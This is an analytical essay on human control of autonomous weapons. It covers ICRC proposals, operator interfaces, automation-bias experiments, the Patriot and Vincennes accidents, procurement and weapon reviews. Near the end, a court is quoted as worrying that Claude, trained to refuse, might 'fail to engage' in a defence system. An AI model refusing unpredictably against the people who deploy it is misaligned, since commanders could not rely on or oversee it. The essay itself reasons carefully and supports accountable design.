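The claim is convincing but incomplete. Objects that are military by nature tend to have few civilian lookalikes, so the rule should also reduce mistaken identity. But it restricts what the commander may attack without making the sensor better at recognizing it. An army truck may be military by nature and still share its chassis, shape and heat pattern with a civilian model. The commander also needs the other limits to address cases where a tank's crew is trying to surrender or the tank is next to a hospital.

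In their joint study with the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues were a little more permissive. They were particularly concerned about target profiles that included objects used by both fighters and civilians "unless all civilian objects of this type were reliably excluded" from the area. Under this exception, a munition could attack pickup trucks in a closed military zone. The ICRC's later proposal does not contain the exception. An army would lose some lawful attacks under the stricter rule, but it would no longer have to rely on a commander's belief that a zone is free of civilian objects.

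The ICRC notes that the May 2025 version of the rolling text contained the restriction, as did the December version in different words. The restriction was later removed. The December version would have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", whereas the usual legal term is "military objectives". A bus full of soldiers is a military objective, but few people would call it a military object, so the December wording could mean almost the same as "by nature". But a government that disliked the restriction could read "military objects" as a synonym for "military objectives", and the clause would then only have repeated existing law.

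The draft report circulated on 7 July 2026, according to UNODA's list of documents, no longer contained the restriction and listed four control measures instead of December's five. The ICRC complained in August that the removal, together with the lack of a ban on targeting people, significantly undermined the text. It proposed a short provision to restore the restriction, explicitly worded as "military objectives by nature". The chair did not mention adding it when he described his revised draft on 3 September, so it was probably absent from the adopted text as well.

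The rule would restrict weapons used by both sides in Ukraine. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks at a petrol station. Such tanks are not military by nature, even if the army buys fuel there. The rule would also restrict Ukrainian munitions that hunt trucks whenever the software chooses the truck, at least where the enemy has requisitioned civilian vehicles. Governments at war, or preparing for one, therefore have reason to resist it.

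### People as targets

The ICRC's other proposal is to ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as those whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

A person's legal status changes faster than any vehicle's, often in ways a sensor cannot detect. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of legal violations. It mentions the rule against denying quarter, which forbids conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. If a weapon attacks every human shape in a trench and cannot recognize raised hands, nobody there can surrender.

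Mission limits do little to protect soldiers who are trying to surrender. An army could fence off a strip of land, warn the population and activate a gun that fires at anyone who enters. The fence might keep out nearly all civilians, but the gun would still shoot an enemy soldier who crossed the strip to surrender. Using the gun for a short time and in a small area would reduce the number of such cases, but it would not make the gun any better at recognizing them.

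The ICRC also warns that, beyond the battlefield, police forces might adopt the weapons and armed groups and criminals might acquire them. Human rights law permits police to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the November conference. A ban among states would not stop a criminal from converting a commercial drone, but it would leave fewer purpose-built weapons to steal, copy or buy.

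The ban would still permit a munition to attack a troop carrier, which may kill ten soldiers, because the target profile represents the vehicle. The distinction may seem arbitrary to the soldiers. The justification is that a sensor can identify a troop carrier far more reliably than it can identify a person who is still fighting. Because this argument is about error, it would weaken if sensors improved. People who consider it wrong in principle for a machine to select a human being would have to explain why it may select a vehicle with people inside.

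### The case for leaving the limits to each state

Several governments accept such limits as good practice but don't want a treaty to prescribe them. In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed non-binding principles and practices, which each country would implement in its own system. A few months later a group of eight states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a complete draft protocol with prohibitions and annual compliance reports. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) describes both.

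The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules because they consider the existing ones sufficient, according to ThePrint. In March 2026 the American delegation also rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a publication of a women's peace organization that campaigns for a ban, reports that some other delegations also objected to concepts that do not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that states should judge the safeguards by whether they could meet present challenges, not by how old the concepts were. The ICRC told the same meeting that the text should restate the rules, clarify how the law applies to these weapons and add specific measures.

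Opponents of a "by nature" rule do more than defend old wording. Existing law already forbids an attack on a bus that has returned to civilian use. The rule would also forbid some attacks that are lawful today, such as a strike on a column of requisitioned trucks in a desert with no civilian within fifty kilometres. A commander who could not send a munition might instead risk a pilot's life or use artillery, which might do more damage.

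However, the existing rules depend on the commander's forecast, which can quickly prove wrong, as the refugee example shows. If it does, the legal test is whether her expectation was reasonable, and outsiders seldom have the information to judge that. They can much more easily check whether the target was a tank or a bus. A fixed rule gives up a few lawful strikes in exchange for limits that other governments can check. The case for such a rule is strongest when the targets are people, because lawful strikes on them seem hardest to separate from unlawful ones. It is weaker for trucks in an empty desert, where an exception like the one Boulanin and colleagues allowed might preserve most of the benefit.

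The choice remains open. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but this did not commit them to either of the ICRC's limits. At the November conference, some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the mandate uses "develop" instead, Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The conference president expects the next two years of talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Until then, each army decides how large an area its munitions may search, for how long, and whether they may target people.

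## The operator and the interface

Mission limits hold even if nobody is watching the weapon. When an operator must approve each engagement or can stop it, control also depends on what she sees and how she reacts. If she is many kilometers from the target, she learns almost everything she knows about the weapon through its interface, meaning the screens, buttons and software she uses to monitor and command it.

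In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for UNIDIR, Puscas (2022) names three properties that an interface must support. A weapon is observable if the operator can follow its status, predictable if she understands how it behaves, and directable if she can influence it. A weapon can have one of these properties without the others. For example, an operator may see a munition diving at a radar beside a school but have no abort function to stop it.

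### What the operator has to see

Suppose a loitering munition has found a radar and circles for 30 seconds before it dives. The operator needs five things from the interface to use those seconds well.

| The interface provides | For example | If it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's state | "Searching", "target selected" or "attacking", and whether the link works | She thinks the munition is waiting for her consent when it is about to dive |
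| The selected target, and why | The radar's position and picture, and the signal that matched | She checks a different radar, or misses that a civilian model sends a similar signal |
| Certainty | How often similar matches have been wrong | She treats a weak match like a strong one |
| Time left | Seconds until the last moment at which an abort works | She is still checking when that moment passes |
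| A way to refuse or stop | One control that always does the same thing, and a confirmation | She aborts the wrong munition, or assumes that her order arrived |

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers part of this list. Its clause on interfaces, which Puscas quotes from the 2012 edition, requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, to give traceable feedback on the system's status, and to provide procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The clause does not mention certainty or the time left.

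An American display for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight, shows timing clearly. The engineer Mary Cummings describes one screen with a map of all missiles and targets beside a time bar. The bar marks when each missile was launched, when it will hit and when its fuel will run out, all against the actual time. The controller can compare missiles at a glance without mental arithmetic.

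To have what engineers call situation awareness, an operator must notice the relevant things, then understand them, then judge what will happen next. She may notice a vehicle near the radar, understand that it is a bus letting children out, and expect them still to be there in 20 seconds. A camera picture helps her notice the bus, but she may not recognize it if the picture is blurred, and no picture can show how long the children will stay.

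It is hard to show an operator how certain a system is. Some designers have proposed displaying a percentage, such as an 87 percent probability that an object is a legitimate target. Puscas asks whether 87 percent is enough to attack, what the other 13 percent means, and whether the screen should show 87 percent certainty or 13 percent uncertainty. The phrase "legitimate target" is also misleading, because the software can estimate only how well a signal fits a profile. An operator who reads the number as a legal assessment will stop checking too early.

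The display should still show the system's uncertainty. Puscas also cites studies in which information about a system's uncertainty improved people's performance, including when they had to take over from it. A warning that names the likely confusion, for instance with a certain type of weather radar, would probably help more than a bare percentage because the operator would know what to look for.

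An explanation of why the software selected a target takes time to read. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tested explanations with seven health-care professionals, who had to decide which patients got a hospital bed or intensive care in a simulated pandemic. In one round, a computer gave advice with explanations. The participants mostly ignored the explanations because they felt under extreme time pressure, although they later rated them fairly useful. In a later round, the computer made every decision and the participants only watched. One of them complained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

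The advice itself had more influence, and many participants changed their decision when it differed from their own opinion. One said that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from ten non-experts. Seven participants are far too few for percentages, and the study tested triage rather than targeting. It is still worrying that people with relevant experience deferred to advice without checking where it came from.

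### Why attention fails

People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Puscas thinks it unreasonable to expect a supervisor to stay constantly vigilant, and notes that researchers have found problems with passive monitoring even among experienced air traffic controllers. An expert she interviewed described control centers where nothing happens for a long time and then the operator suddenly has to make sense of an emergency. The expert did not think even a good interface makes this easy.

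The more reliable the automation, the less likely the operator is to know what is going on when it fails, and the less practice she has in taking over. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the tallest trees fall farthest. If a munition has selected the right kind of radar two hundred times in a row, its operator has learned that checking is pointless and has no experience of a case in which checking was needed.

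The British defence ministry has suggested keeping operators busy with useful searches, such as for defined objects or anomalies. Designers can also add prompts to check the weapon's status. The experts Puscas interviewed had more confidence in meaningful tasks. This seems right, because if an operator can dismiss a prompt without looking at the picture, her response shows only that she is awake.

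Operators can also be wrong about how much the machine is doing. In research on cars, crashes happened when drivers believed the car was more automated than it was at that moment. With weapons, it is at least as dangerous to believe the machine is less automated than it is. For example, a ship's gun might have one mode in which it waits for approval and another in which it fires unless stopped. An operator who believes the gun is waiting for approval when it is in the other mode will take her time over an unclear radar track while the gun is about to fire. The current mode therefore has to be impossible to overlook, and the gun should not change modes without alerting her.

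### Following wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is easier to study than a lapse of attention because researchers can give people wrong advice and count how often they take it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants classified aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. After five practice pictures with feedback, they classified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the aircraft's features hidden. They then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

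They did so 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to see its limits.

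The differences are modest, and changing an answer is not always a sign of bias, since someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their first answer. On average, participants classified only 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, barely better than chance.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tested whether soldiers behave differently. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The paper compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where the visible features were enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. These rates include trials with correct advice, about half of the total, in which this error was impossible.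 In trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice round, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

This is encouraging for armies, and Kahn and colleagues describe it as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It does not show that military training was the reason. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI from the start, and took the test three years after the public did, when far more people had seen a chatbot confidently give a wrong answer. The experiment also counts cadets as biased only if they changed their answer. A cadet who mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy before the AI made the same mistake would not count as biased, although a real weapon would still have attacked the aircraft.

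The cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6 percent when told that testing was still going on. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment both advisers were designed to be wrong equally often. The cadets trusted a label, which is sensible only if the people who issue such labels have tested the systems properly.

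Distrust can also do harm by making operators reject correct warnings. The West Point study reports that both cadets and members of the public failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. The number of trials in the calculation almost equals the number of easier pictures with AI advice, so the calculation seems to include many in which the advice agreed with the first answer and there was nothing to change. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that nearly half of all good advice was wasted.

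### What a weak check is worth

Suppose 5 percent of a weapon's proposed engagements are wrong, and the operator who approves them catches 40 percent of those errors. Of 1,000 proposals, 50 are wrong. The operator stops 20 of these, and the other 30, or 3 percent of all proposals, go ahead.

That result assumes that she never refuses a correct proposal. The table shows what happens if she does.

| Operator | Wrong engagements | Correct proposals refused | Share of engagements that are wrong |
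|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Catches 40% of errors, refuses nothing else | 30 | 0 | 3.1% |
| Refuses 40% of all proposals at random | 30 | 380 | 5.0% |
| Catches 90% of errors, refuses 10% of correct proposals | 5 | 95 | 0.6% |

An operator who refuses 40 percent of attacks at random prevents, on average, as many wrong engagements as one who catches 40 percent of the errors, but only because the weapon attacks less. Each attack approved at random is as likely to be wrong as if nobody had checked it. To show that its operators exercise judgment, an army would therefore have to report how often they were right as well as how often they refused.

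The number of proposals matters as much as the error rate. Kahn and colleagues describe an American corps in which twenty people using the Maven Smart System, software for finding targets, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. Maven is decision-support software, not an autonomous weapon, but its users face the same task of checking proposals. A staff that produces 100 targets a day with a 5 percent error rate makes five mistakes a day. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 and a weak check cuts the error rate to 3 percent, the staff makes thirty mistakes a day.

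Better software reduces errors but may also weaken the operator's check on them. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the error rate fell from 5 percent to 1 percent and the operator, used to good proposals, caught only 10 percent of the mistakes, nine wrong engagements would remain per 1,000 proposals instead of thirty. Civilians would be safer, but the operator would prevent one error instead of twenty. People who value human control for its results should welcome this change, while those who want a person to make the decision would lose most of what they wanted. Both groups will be in trouble if conditions change in a way that the software cannot recognize.

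### Approving and supervising

If an operator's attention lapses and she does not respond, a weapon that needs her approval will not attack, but one she only supervises can.

In another version of the 1,000-proposal example, the operator does not see 30 percent of the proposals because she is tired or busy. Among those she sees, she catches 40 percent of the errors and refuses no correct proposals.

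| Per 1,000 proposals | Approving operator | Supervising operator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals she never sees | 15, none attacked | 15, all attacked |
| Wrong proposals she sees and lets through | 21 | 21 |
| Total wrong engagements | 21 | 36 |
| Correct targets lost because she was not looking | 285 | 0 |

Letting 285 targets go to avoid 15 wrong strikes may be acceptable for a munition over a town, but it would be disastrous for a ship under missile attack. The ship's case for supervision does not apply to weapons that attack trucks.

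The table probably overstates how well the supervisor would perform. It gives both operators the same chance of catching an error, but the supervisor also has to act before the weapon strikes, and she has less reason to examine each case because the attack goes ahead if she does nothing. Kahn and colleagues point to research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action with the same outcome. The supervisor may therefore expect less blame for letting a wrong attack through than an operator who approved it would. She may also hesitate to interrupt an attack, because everyone would see that a mistaken interruption was hers. The experiments on blame did not involve weapons, so this is only a plausible guess about operators.

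Approval typically fails when it becomes routine. An operator who has approved two hundred targets may approve the next one before she has looked at it. Requiring her to first mark the target on the picture herself, without seeing the software's choice, would make this harder. It would also slow down every engagement, including those in which the software is correct.

When the computer took over, the health-care professionals all found it uncomfortable to watch decisions they could not overrule. They did not feel responsible for those decisions, although the computer followed priorities they had stated in a questionnaire beforehand. Van der Waa and colleagues would count such a system as under meaningful human control if its behavior matches people's values and rules and they feel in control. Feeling in control is an odd condition for weapons, because a commander can feel in control of a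 munition she has misunderstood, and her discomfort with one she cannot recall may be justified.

Most experiments are more informative about approving than about supervising. A supervisor's characteristic error is failing to act when the machine gives no alert. The West Point study, for example, could not measure this error because participants always received advice before they could correct anything.

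### How many weapons one person can watch

Armies hope one person will control many weapons. In a simple model, the number depends on how long a weapon can be left alone and how much attention it then needs. If a munition can fly for 60 seconds without help and then needs 10 seconds of the operator's time, she can look after six others while it flies, so she can control seven in all. But before she decides anything, she has to recall where the munition is and what surrounds it. If that takes another 10 seconds for each munition, she can manage only four.

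Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found the same effect in simulations with unmanned aircraft. Their estimates of how many aircraft one operator could handle fell by up to 67 percent once they included the time aircraft spent waiting for her. The aircraft waited mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The estimate still fell by 36 percent under "management by exception", where the system acts by itself unless the operator objects, so she doesn't have to give orders but still has to understand what is going on.

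*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports that earlier simulations put the number of aircraft one person could control at between 1 and 12, depending on how much the aircraft did by themselves. A reduction of 36 percent would lower the upper figure from 12 to fewer than 8, and a reduction of 67 percent would lower it to about 4. None of these numbers is a safe limit for weapons, because they describe a steady flow of work, whereas several munitions may find targets in the same ten seconds. Delay is also more dangerous with weapons because it can result in a bystander's death, while a delayed reconnaissance drone may only waste some fuel.

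A designer can reduce the operator's load by automating the right parts of the job. Cummings and Guerlain broke the Tomahawk controller's work into gathering information, interpreting it and deciding, to find out which steps a computer could take over. They considered it equally important to recognize where automation should not be used. A computer is better at the tedious work of calculating which missiles have enough fuel to reach a new target, but a person should judge whether that target is worth the risk to the houses next to it.

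### The Patriot in 2003

In 2003, during the Iraq war, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Patriot could engage by itself unless its crew objected, so in principle a person could have prevented both engagements.

Puscas takes the details from Cummings (2006), *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. The displays were confusing and at times incorrect. The operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution and lacked proper training for a complex system that acted unless they intervened. An operator can press a button in 10 seconds, but that is very little time to find out that the screen is wrong, especially if the screen is the main source of information.

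Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The system first misidentified aircraft, and an established practice of leaving it in its automatic settings then made the error more likely to lead to a launch. In following this practice, the crews were doing roughly what their organization had taught them.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, concluded from his work on such systems that if a crew has had too little training, the weapon it supervises is in practice fully automated. The crew formally supervises it, but the outcome is the same as if they were absent. Hawley thought training had to build real expertise, including an accurate idea of how the system works and where it fails, rather than just teach people which buttons to press. He also doubted that people could stay vigilant for long, which suggests that even an expert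 crew would sometimes miss an error.

In a 2021 study of air-defence systems, Bode and Watts argue that practice has lowered the standard for what counts as control. This could happen if an army fields a weapon whose operators have a few seconds to object, other governments don't complain, and diplomats later cite the weapon as an example of acceptable human control. The Patriot case is a good reason to be careful with Horowitz and Scharre's appeal to weapons already in service, because many countries' use of a weapon does not show that its operators can control it.

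But nobody regarded the two shootdowns as acceptable. They led to investigations, and Hawley's criticism came from within the army. Practice therefore includes complaints about bad control as well as bad control itself. Bode and Watts's point is strongest where governments treat an operator's presence as sufficient without asking how often she could have noticed an error.

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter. Puscas blames too much trust in the ship's Aegis combat system and a poor display, which gave the impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis identified the airliner correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The accounts are compatible if Aegis held the right data and displayed it badly. But they support opposite advice to crews,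 so it can be hard to draw the right lesson from the accident. A navy that taught its sailors only to distrust the system might cause another one.

### From the laboratory to combat

Nobody in these experiments was afraid. The West Point cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and received a tiny course bonus for it. An operator in combat may have been awake for twenty hours, may believe that the next track on her screen is a missile aimed at her, and faces an enemy who is trying to deceive her sensors. Stress could make her cling to the machine's advice or, as in one account of the *Vincennes* incident, to her own first impression. We cannot tell from the experiments which is more likely.

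The experiments also use questions with a known answer, such as whether an aircraft in a picture is friendly or hostile. Other targets are harder to classify, such as an army truck that may be carrying civilians. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, criticizes earlier research for relying on brief encounters and on dilemmas with only two options. About half of the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, so participants who noticed had good reason to distrust it. A weapon with that error rate would not be deployed. Operators of a more accurate weapon would see few errors and, if the research on reliable automation applies to them, would miss a larger share of them.

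These experiments also did not use language models. The advice on aircraft came from a script, and the triage computer followed simple rules. A language model could add a fluent justification to a wrong proposal, and Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors tend to look plausible. It is not yet known whether soldiers would catch fewer errors if a language model justified them.

Combat also provides poor data, because armies investigate disasters but rarely learn how many wrong proposals operators stopped or how many wrong strikes nobody noticed. In a laboratory, researchers can compare two displays under the same conditions, but the results are more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting how many people a weapon will wrongly kill.

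Those who defend human supervision can reply that the failures come from bad displays, poor training and too many weapons per person, all of which armies can change. There is some evidence for each. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested experienced US Navy decision makers in demanding coastal scenarios and found that they periodically lost track of the situation when using the displays of the time, so the navy had reason to improve its equipment before blaming the operators. Kahn and colleagues summarize research suggesting that the most effective designs make users check the output independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. In their own research, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The simulations with unmanned aircraft give a clear reason to assign fewer aircraft to each person.

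None of these measures brings the error rate close to zero. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. If better displays and training raised the share of errors that an operator catches from 40 to 70 percent, the 3 percent of wrong engagements in the earlier example would fall to 1.5 percent. Halving the number of wrong strikes would be well worth the money, but an army that then doubled the number of proposals would carry out as many wrong strikes as before.

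Governments have recognized the problem in general terms. The rolling text of May 2025 asked states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", wording loose enough that a state could comply by giving operators a one-hour lecture. A more demanding clause might require armies to insert known errors into exercises and record how many their operators catch. Armies would then at least be measuring whether operators check, rather than assuming they do.

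Even that would not help if the operator had orders to accept the machine's output. Kahn and colleagues think something like this happened with Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If a commander orders staff to treat every match above a certain score as a target, an operator who approves a wrong match is following a rule rather than showing automation bias, because the commander made the decision when setting the score.

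## Control built in before use: design, testing, legal review and training

A commander can use only the forms of control that other people built into the weapon. Long before she sets a targeting score, they have decided what it can recognize, how long it can fly and whether it can receive a stop command.

In 2018 the Group of Governmental Experts published a chart of the stages in a weapon's life at which people are involved. The stages, in order, are political direction before development; research and development; testing, evaluation and certification; deployment, training, command and control; use and abort; and assessment after use. In 2019 the group added a guiding principle that interaction between humans and machines may take various forms at various stages, and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with humanitarian law. The right kind and amount of interaction depend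 on the operational context and on the weapon as a whole.

The chart is useful because it includes decisions that a debate about the moment of firing leaves out. But neither text specifies how much people must do at each stage. A government could test a weapon thoroughly, build it without a stop command and still claim to follow the principle. States also disagree about whether early control can be enough.

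The table shows how work is typically divided for the munition that searches a district for one model of army truck, though the division varies between countries.

| Stage | Who decides | What it fixes for later users | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Senior officers, defence ministry | Type of target, range, need for a link | Requirements document |
| Design | The supplier's engineers | Sensors, training data, timer, abort function | Specifications, data records |
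| Purchase | Procurement officials and supplier | What the supplier must deliver and prove | Contract |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | Lawful uses and restrictions | Legal opinion, often confidential |
| Testing | Test engineers, and the official who accepts their results | Conditions in which anyone knows the error rate | Test plan, data, failures |
| Training | The armed service | What crews and commanders know about the weapon's limits | Course material, certificates |
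| Deployment | Commanders | Search area, duration, default after a lost link | Orders, mission file |
| Update | Supplier and program office | The weapon's new behavior | Version history, new test results |
| Investigation | Commanders, investigators, perhaps prosecutors | Corrections and punishment | Report, stored data |

### The requirement and the contract

Suppose the army asks for a munition that destroys supply trucks 50 kilometers behind the front "even under jamming". The person who writes that phrase may be thinking only of reliability, but the engineers will probably meet the requirement with a munition that attacks without a communications link, so no one will be able to stop the attack. They would design a different weapon if the requirement also said that a person must confirm the truck before the link fails.

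*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), argues that armies should turn their principles into testable requirements before they invite bids, because safeguards may be hard to add later. It also argues that governments should publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols. For the truck munition, a requirement might allow no more than one false match per thousand civilian vehicles. The ministry could then refuse a delivery that failed to meet it, which would be difficult if the contract required only "reliable" software.

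The contract also determines whether the buyer can check the product. If the supplier withholds the training data, the ministry's testers and lawyers may have to rely almost entirely on the supplier's own account. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that contracts oblige suppliers to share the documents needed for legal review and provide for new assessments as the software changes. They also insist that states have their own experts, or trusted outside ones, to test suppliers' claims. Before negotiating a contract, officials should ask whether the army needs AI for the task.

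Armed forces want new equipment quickly, however. The US Air Force conceived its F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011, whereas two defence technology companies told a British parliamentary committee that AI products take weeks or months. Britain has since limited equipment programs to five years and digital ones to three, and prefers to field a minimal version quickly and improve it in service. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online marketplace with more than a thousand products. Suppliers there reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

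Fielding a minimal version is reasonable for many kinds of equipment. For an autonomous weapon, what that version includes matters a great deal, because if the supplier postpones the abort function to the second version, the first crews will use the weapon in combat without one.

### When the supplier sets the limits

The American AI company Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with its language model Claude under terms that excluded "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute that followed, drawing on the later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later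 the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

"Any lawful use" can include fully autonomous weapons, because American policy does not require an operator to approve each attack. Anthropic wanted a limit stricter than the law, and the Pentagon would not accept one from a supplier.

In August a federal judge in California found Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk invalid under one statute and an unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to a law firm's summary, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under another statute by two votes to one. Another firm's analysis, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the first statute applies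 only to suppliers with a bad motive and that the appeals court read no such requirement into the second.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic could enforce its contract by training Claude to refuse, so a defence system that relied on the model might "fail to engage" when needed. The dissenting judge replied that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for a US company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

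Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The majority is right that a commander needs to know in advance when her software will refuse, since an unexpected refusal during a missile attack could kill her crew. But this is an argument against unclear limits. A munition that will not attack outside its assigned area also fails to engage, and the Pentagon's own directive requires that behavior. A refusal that buyer and supplier have agreed on, documented and tested is an ordinary design limit.

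They still have to decide who may set the limit. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, welcomed the ruling because it meant that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Voters can remove a government but not a supplier's management. But a company is less free to refuse a sale if it risks a national security designation whenever it rejects a contract term.

Supplier limits give civilians little protection, because a ministry can buy from a competitor. A company's terms also may not restrain every user. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, carried a minicomputer that its maker does not sell in Russia.

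### The duty to review new weapons

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the state to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers weapons bought abroad as well as those developed at home. It begins at the study stage, so lawyers should see the truck munition while the design can still change.

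The words "some or all" matter for autonomous weapons. Whether the truck munition is lawful depends on where the army uses it, so unconditional approval would be of little use to the commander. A better legal opinion would approve it only for open country with little civilian traffic and for searches no longer than an hour, giving her legal limits as well as technical ones.

Lawyers who review a rifle look mainly at what its bullets do to the body, because a soldier does the aiming. In an autonomous weapon, software does much of the aiming, so the lawyers need testers to tell them how often it picks the wrong object and in what conditions. The testers first need the lawyers to define a wrong object, for instance by saying whether an army truck with a red cross on it counts. If the lawyers first see the weapon after the final test, the ministry will already have paid for it and will be reluctant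 to accept a rejection.

Goussac and Boulanin point out several gaps in Article 36. It binds only parties to the Protocol. It does not define "new", which makes it hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. It also does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare", so a program that ranks targets for a human might escape review on the ground that it is not a weapon. States do not have to publish their conclusions, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a review was careful or a formality.

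The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS repeats the duty almost word for word but introduces it with "should", and encourages states to share their practices voluntarily. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, objects that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation and argues that the other measures should become obligations too. The draft says its measures add to existing legal duties, so parties to the Protocol would remain bound by those duties. For other states, "should" would at least express an expectation.

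### Two approvals in Washington

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the last known edition of Directive 3000.09, sets out one of the most detailed public procedures for approving autonomous weapons.

The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development. Before the armed forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

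Before development, the officials examine mainly the design and the plans. They must verify, for example, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets, that a test plan exists and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they must verify that the weapon has been tested in realistic conditions, including against possible enemy countermeasures, that training is available and that the lawyers have finished their review. Somebody must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

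The directive also requires the interface to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. In notes published by CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre identifies this last requirement as new since 2012 and links it to the spread of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

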